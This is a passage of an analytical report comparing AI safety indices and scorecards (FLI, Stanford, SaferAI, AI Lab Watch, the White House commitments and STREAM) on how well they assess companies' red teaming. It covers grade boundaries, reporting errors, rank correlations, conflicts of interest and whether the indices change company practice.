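The institute could publish each company's highest and lowest grades in a domain without naming the reviewers who gave them. It could also calculate a weighted kappa, a version of the statistic that counts a C+ and a B- as a smaller disagreement than a C+ and an F. Either would show readers how far to trust an average without exposing individual reviewers to pressure from the companies.

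### Small changes near a grade boundary

Converting scores to letters also hides how much a score has changed. OpenAI earned a C with a score of 2.10 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). In December 2025 its score rose by 0.21 to 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. By July 2026 its score had fallen by only 0.03, to 2.28, but that returned its grade to a C, and the July report marks the change with a downward arrow.

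The table compares the last two editions. The final column assumes that the institute rounds down, as its published grades suggest.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score | Nearest boundary in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | 0.04 short of a B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | 0.02 short of a C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | 0.01 above the minimum for a C |
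| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 0.02 above the minimum for a D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | 0.12 short of a D |
| Alibaba | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | 0.13 short of a D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 0.05 short of a D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | 0.23 short of a D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | – | 0.37 short of a D- |

Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much as OpenAI's, and Alibaba's fell even more, but Google DeepMind and Alibaba both kept their grades. Axios correctly reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but their scores differ by 0.27. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are much harder to dismiss, since each lost more than half a point.

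Five of the nine companies were within 0.05 of a grade boundary, close enough that one reviewer might have changed their overall grade. Suppose three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI from a C+ to a B-, a difference of 0.4. The domain average would rise by 0.13, and the overall score, which averages six domains, would rise by 0.022. That would take OpenAI from 2.28 to just over 2.3 and restore its C+. If one reviewer lowered Google DeepMind from a B- to a C+, its overall grade would drop to a C-. If all seven reviewers had graded the domain, the same change would move the overall score by less than 0.01. The institute doesn't disclose how many reviewers graded each domain, so readers can't tell how easily one reviewer could change these grades.

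The numerical scores are therefore a better guide than the letter grades to whether a company has changed. But they are less precise than their two decimal places suggest, because they average an unknown number of personal judgements.

### Mistakes in the published reports

Some inconsistencies come from how the reports were written, not from the scoring. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic a total of 46 in most of their paper but 43 in a passage on members of the Frontier Model Forum. They give Meta 28 in the same passage and 31 elsewhere.

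The published average shows that the correct totals are 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta. An average of 40.69 across 13 companies means 529 points in all. With those two totals, the 11 companies whose totals appear in the paper have 471 points. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 29, which accounts for the remaining 58. If Anthropic had 43 and Meta 28, the overall average would be 40.2. These lower totals may be left over from an earlier draft, which might also explain why the abstract gives the average as 40.

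The paper also gives two figures for Meta's fall between 2024 and 2025. The correct one is 29 points, from 60 to 31. The other, 23 points, is Meta's fall from 2023 to 2025. The average score for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta is 30 in the introduction and 25.3 later in the paper, but only 30 fits their final scores. None of these errors affects the Risks scores, which match the paper's lists of the companies that earned each point.

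The AI Safety Index has errors of its own. In the July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C in the results table and a C+ in the paragraph above it. The institute almost certainly intended the C, because it fits the downward arrow. No single rounding rule could produce the grades in the paragraph, because rounding down would give OpenAI a C and rounding to the nearest grade would raise Anthropic's 2.66 to a B-. The report also refers to "eight companies" before listing nine.

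In the Risk Assessment sheet that the panel read, the summary of Chinese regulation mistakenly refers to DeepSeek's R1 instead of V4, the model being assessed. The text was probably left over from an earlier edition. The error is unlikely to have changed DeepSeek's grade, because the sheet lists no risk testing for V4.

The most important error for red teaming is the institute's praise of Meta's bug bounty for covering catastrophic risks, which appears in both the executive summary and the results. According to the institute's own grading sheet, the programme covers only privacy and security flaws. The institute doesn't explain whether the praise came from a panellist or from staff who summarised the panel's comments. If a panellist graded Meta believing that the bounty covered catastrophic risks, its D+ for Risk Assessment may be slightly too high. If staff added the praise afterwards, the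 grade is unaffected, but anyone who reads only the summary will think that Meta pays outsiders to look for catastrophic risks in its models.

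## Does a higher score mean better red teaming?

Scorers may agree about what a company disclosed but still learn little about how well it tested. Nobody has directly measured the quality of companies' red teaming, so readers can check the scores only against each other and against other researchers' assessments. These checks show broad agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but much less agreement about other companies. They also cast doubt on whether IBM's full marks for Risks in Stanford's index are evidence of good red teaming.

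### Do the indices rank companies alike?

The table uses the part of each index closest to red teaming and includes every company that at least two of the indices scored. The AI Safety Index column gives the Risk Assessment grades from December 2025, the month Stanford published its scores. SaferAI has no single score for testing, so its column is an unweighted average of five criteria: open-ended red teaming, elicitation, outside replication of capability tests, outside replication of safeguard tests, and outside verification of safeguards. The AI Lab Watch column gives Stein-Perlman's last scores for risk assessment.

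| Company | Stanford, Risks | AI Safety Index, Risk Assessment | SaferAI, five testing criteria | AI Lab Watch, risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | B | 37% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 60% | B | 33% | 34% |
| Google | 20% | C+ | 12% | 29% |
| Meta | 20% | D | 12% | 6% |
| xAI | 0% | D | 2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | D | – | 0% |
| Alibaba | 0% | D | – | – |
| Amazon | 40% | – | 12% | – |
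| Microsoft | – | – | 17% | 1% |

The dates are close but don't match. Stanford scored models from May 2025, while the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 8 November.

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same companies. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Companies with equal scores each get the average of the places they occupy, so Anthropic and OpenAI each get a rank of 1.5 when they tie for first.

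| Indices compared | Shared companies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford and AI Safety Index | 7 | 0.84 |
| Stanford and SaferAI | 6 | 0.94 |
| Stanford and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.75 |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.89 |
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.94 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.60 |

All six correlations are positive, and some are high, but they come from very few companies. With five companies, luck is an unlikely explanation only if the two rankings are identical. With six, the correlation must reach about 0.89, and with seven, about 0.79. Three of the six pairs meet these thresholds.

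Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the correlation between the Stanford and AI Safety Index scores falls from 0.84 to 0.41.

One of the largest disagreements is over Google. Stanford rated it level with Meta and DeepSeek, while the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both rated it clearly ahead of them. Timing probably explains much of this. Google published its Gemini 2.5 results late, but well before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the AI Safety Index. Google had also returned the institute's survey.

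Microsoft has the third-highest SaferAI average in the table but only 1% from AI Lab Watch. SaferAI gave it 75% for what it promises about elicitation in its safety framework, whereas Stein-Perlman looked for tests that Microsoft had carried out. DeepSeek's 20% from Stanford is a single point for publishing a list of risks, and Stein-Perlman gave it no credit for the list.

The indices could agree and still all be wrong in the same way, because they draw on many of the same company documents and the AI Safety Index uses material from two of the others. A persuasive report of a weak test could raise a company's standing in several of them.

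The AI Safety Index panel was unimpressed even by the testing it graded highest. It gave Anthropic a B in December 2025, but the Future of Life Institute advised the company to move beyond "fragmented, weak-validity, task-based assessments" and to use credibly independent outside evaluators. The institute gave Google DeepMind similar advice and objected that Google chose and paid its own evaluators. The B therefore meant that Anthropic tested better than most of its competitors, but it did not mean that the panel trusted the tests.

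### Do the scores reward paperwork?

Companies that wrote their own Stanford reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and companies whose reports the index team compiled averaged 25. The gap is wider for Risks, where the seven companies that wrote their own reports earned 17 of 35 possible points (49%) and the other six earned 4 of 30 (13%). Anthropic earned three of those four points.

Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that companies put new information in their reports, including facts no outsider could have found. As evidence, they cite the share of indicators on which only company-written reports scored. That share was 59% in the part of the index on the resources used to build a model and 17%, or about five of 30 indicators, in the part that includes Risks.

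Two of those five are Risks indicators. Only IBM earned the point for reproducible tests, and only IBM and Writer earned the one for disclosing outside testers and their terms. This fits the explanation, since a company's contract with a red-teaming firm is likely to stay private until somebody asks.

The other explanation is that companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that writing a report can't help much with, because they depend on something a company has already made public, such as its model's weights or its terms of use. The companies that wrote reports still did better, averaging 4.6 points against 3.5 for those that didn't.

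That difference looks modest because every company earned the point for two of the six indicators, the change log and the terms of use. On the other four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, or 65% and 38%. This gap is almost as wide as the one in the whole index, so selection may matter more than Wan and colleagues suggest, but four indicators and 13 companies are too few to settle the question.

Companies also gained by replying to their draft scores. The response phase, in August and September 2025, added 9.71 points to the average. This increase reflected better explanations and fuller disclosure; it could hardly reflect better testing before release, because the companies had released the models months earlier.

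Of the six companies that hadn't written reports, Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek as having engaged during the response phase. Their final scores averaged 39 points, while the other four companies averaged 18. (DeepSeek's total of 32 follows from its published overlap with Alibaba's scores.) Again, engaging may have raised their scores, or more open companies may be more willing to engage.

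The Stanford index rewards documentation because its purpose is to get companies to publish information. Readers go wrong when they treat a Risks percentage as a grade for the testing itself.

Companies that return the Future of Life Institute's survey also tend to do better. In July 2026 the five that returned it averaged about 1.6 for Risk Assessment on the institute's numerical scale, and the four that didn't averaged about 0.2. But returning the survey doesn't guarantee a good grade. In December 2025 the institute praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, but gave it a D+. In the next survey, Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside testing, and it received an F.

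### How do outside assessments compare?

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The first commitment was to red-team new models internally and with independent experts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

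Wang and colleagues turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them on red teaming. These three cover internal red teaming, external red teaming, and attention to all the dangers named in the commitment, including weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools, self-replication and bias. Two people independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, a lower rate than Stanford's. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

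| Red-teaming score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 67% | Google, Meta, Nvidia |
| 33% | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 0% | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

Anthropic and OpenAI come first again. Five of these companies also have AI Lab Watch scores for risk assessment, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.95. Six have Stanford Risks scores from 2025, but that correlation is −0.09, so the two orders are essentially unrelated. IBM causes nearly all of the mismatch, and without it the correlation is 0.67.

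IBM scored zero on red teaming in one assessment and full marks on Risks in the other, partly because the evidence had changed. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence months before IBM wrote the Stanford report that named its outside red teamers. The questions also differed. The White House commitment names weapons and cyberattacks. IBM's own list of risks has no category for either, so it would not have satisfied the indicator on coverage.

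Different scorers are less likely to explain the contrast over IBM, because two of the four people who wrote the White House paper, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the Stanford index. Their involvement makes the paper a less independent check on the index, but it also makes the contrast more informative.

The White House scores also show that a company can score differently on doing red teaming and on reporting it. Wang and colleagues gave Google and Meta credit for both internal and external red teaming, but not for reporting the adversarial tests they used to decide whether a model was fit to release. IBM got credit for reporting these tests, but not for internal or external red teaming.

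The STREAM reporting standard, set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, provides a further check. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to develop it. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. For example, a report should state which version of the model the developer tested, how the developer drew out the model's abilities, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A report can meet each criterion fully, partially or not at all.

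*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI's report at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's did no better than 11 of 23 on any test, and Google's did no better than 5 of 19. Google also ranked below the other two on all four indices, though three companies are too few for a useful correlation.

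All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described elicitation, or said concretely what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Yet Stanford gave both OpenAI and Anthropic the point for evaluating risks.

The same study gives an example of a published result that may have hidden a real increase in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

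Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added results from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, but it still shows the possible danger much more clearly than Google's own chart did.

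STREAM is only an indirect check on red teaming. Its first version excludes red teaming and human uplift trials, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that it assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. Applying it also takes judgement. Two analysts independently assessed the reporting of most tests, but only one assessed Google's report before the group discussed it.

### What can't an index check?

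None of these scorecards can show that a test happened as the company described it. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's documented commitments may not match what it does.

Stanford's reproducibility indicator is a partial remedy. Rerunning an evaluation would show whether the model gets the reported score, but not what happened when a red-teaming firm spent a week with an unreleased version.

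McCaslin and colleagues use two cases from other industries to show why this matters. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The researchers don't accuse any AI developer of similar fraud, but they warn about selective reporting, such as publishing results only for a model with its safeguards in place. Such a report would make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak, even if every number in it were accurate.

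Missing disclosure is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero when their search didn't find sufficient evidence, and they acknowledge that a company could be keeping a commitment without publishing proof. Most of the White House commitments didn't require companies to publish anything.

A company's silence about its security can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing that satisfied any of their indicators on protecting model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Stanford index disclosed how they prevented theft of their models. The lists of companies and the rules differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures that their index prompted. Some of those companies presumably had the protections all along. A company that has published nothing about red teaming could likewise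 have done it without disclosing it.

Some companies acknowledge when they don't publish information. In Stanford's 2025 reports, Amazon did so for 33 of the 100 indicators and Google for 30. Such an acknowledgment rarely earns a point, but readers learn more from it than from a blank answer.

An outsider with access to the confidential details could resolve some of the uncertainty. Under STREAM, a developer can leave dangerous details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. The statement counts towards the criterion. This would suit weapons red teaming well, since companies often shouldn't publish the most informative transcripts.

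### Do the publishers have an interest in the results?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and bad grades help it make its case. When it released the July 2026 edition, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. Some of the items it scores also overlap with its aims. These include whether a company returned the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The institute also scores companies' stance on AI safety laws, and in December 2025 it advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws.

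The survey and the superintelligence statement are two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, so they don't affect the Risk Assessment grades. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, the two together could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.14 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. Even that small change could move several companies across a grade boundary.

As a safeguard, the institute leaves the grading to outside experts, chosen partly for having no conflicts of interest, and publishes the evidence they read. But its staff choose the experts, the indicators and the evidence, and some of the experts are campaigners themselves. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Krueger was also a founding research director at Britain's AI Security Institute, which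 tests models for some of the companies he grades.

If these commitments biased the panel, they would be more likely to lower every developer's grade than to change the ranking. The high correlation with AI Lab Watch gives some reassurance about the ranking, although Stein-Perlman shares many of the same concerns. The correlation can't show whether the grades as a whole are too harsh.

At Stanford, the more obvious worry is favouritism towards a partner or employer. The centre that runs the index and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Wan and colleagues also disclose personal ties. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, Shayne Longpre had interned there twice, and Sayash Kapoor had worked at Meta until 2020. Percy Liang had consulted for Microsoft and co-founded the AI company Together AI. Stanford says that it finalised the scores before Klyman joined Google,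 that he stopped working on the project when he joined, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

Bommasani has a different kind of interest because he helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and the index compares companies that signed the code with those that didn't. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average, which reflects well on the code, but Wan and colleagues don't claim the code caused the difference.

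The results show no clear pattern of favouritism. IBM got the top score, but Google, the other partner, scored one out of five on Risks. Critics can also challenge Stanford's published decisions one at a time, which they can't do with the AI Safety Index's confidential grades.

### Do the indices change testing or only reporting?

The best evidence that an index can influence companies comes from Stanford's 2024 edition. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that was also in the 2023 edition disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half of their points. Wan and colleagues also report that companies set up internal processes to prepare their answers.

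The new disclosures were mostly about the human labour behind training data, the computing power used in training, and the policies on what users may do, rather than red teaming. Companies already had most of this information. Several, for example, disclosed that they didn't use human labour for their data. The 16.6 figure therefore shows that an index can get companies to publish more, but not that any company tested more.

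Publication can still lead to change. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publishes a demanding commitment, its competitors can no longer call such a commitment impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index, which Ranking Digital Rights uses to score technology companies on their respect for users' rights. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. It found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information, which suggests that it influenced campaigners more than companies' practices.

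The Future of Life Institute wants its index to encourage a "race to the top" on safety. Later editions allow a rough test of whether it does, because they show what companies did after the institute made its recommendations. In July 2025 the institute advised Google DeepMind to be more open about outside testing for dangerous capabilities and to invest more in it. By July 2026 Google had named three outside testers. The institute advised xAI to publish its evaluations in future model cards, and xAI did so in November 2025 but then stopped returning the institute's survey. In December 2025 the institute asked Meta for fuller model cards and a completed survey, and Meta provided both for its next flagship model.

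The index may have prompted these changes, but new laws and Meta's new leadership could also explain them. Anthropic's record is less encouraging. In December 2025, the institute criticised Anthropic for running no human uplift trial in its latest round of testing. Anthropic ran two such trials for Opus 4.6, then none for Opus 4.7.

Whether a target improves testing probably depends on what a company must do to meet it. A list of risks takes little work to write, and such lists earned nearly half of Stanford's Risks points in 2025. To get credit for an uplift trial, a company has to run one or lie about it. Naming outside testers makes lying riskier, because the testers could contradict the company unless a non-disclosure agreement stops them.
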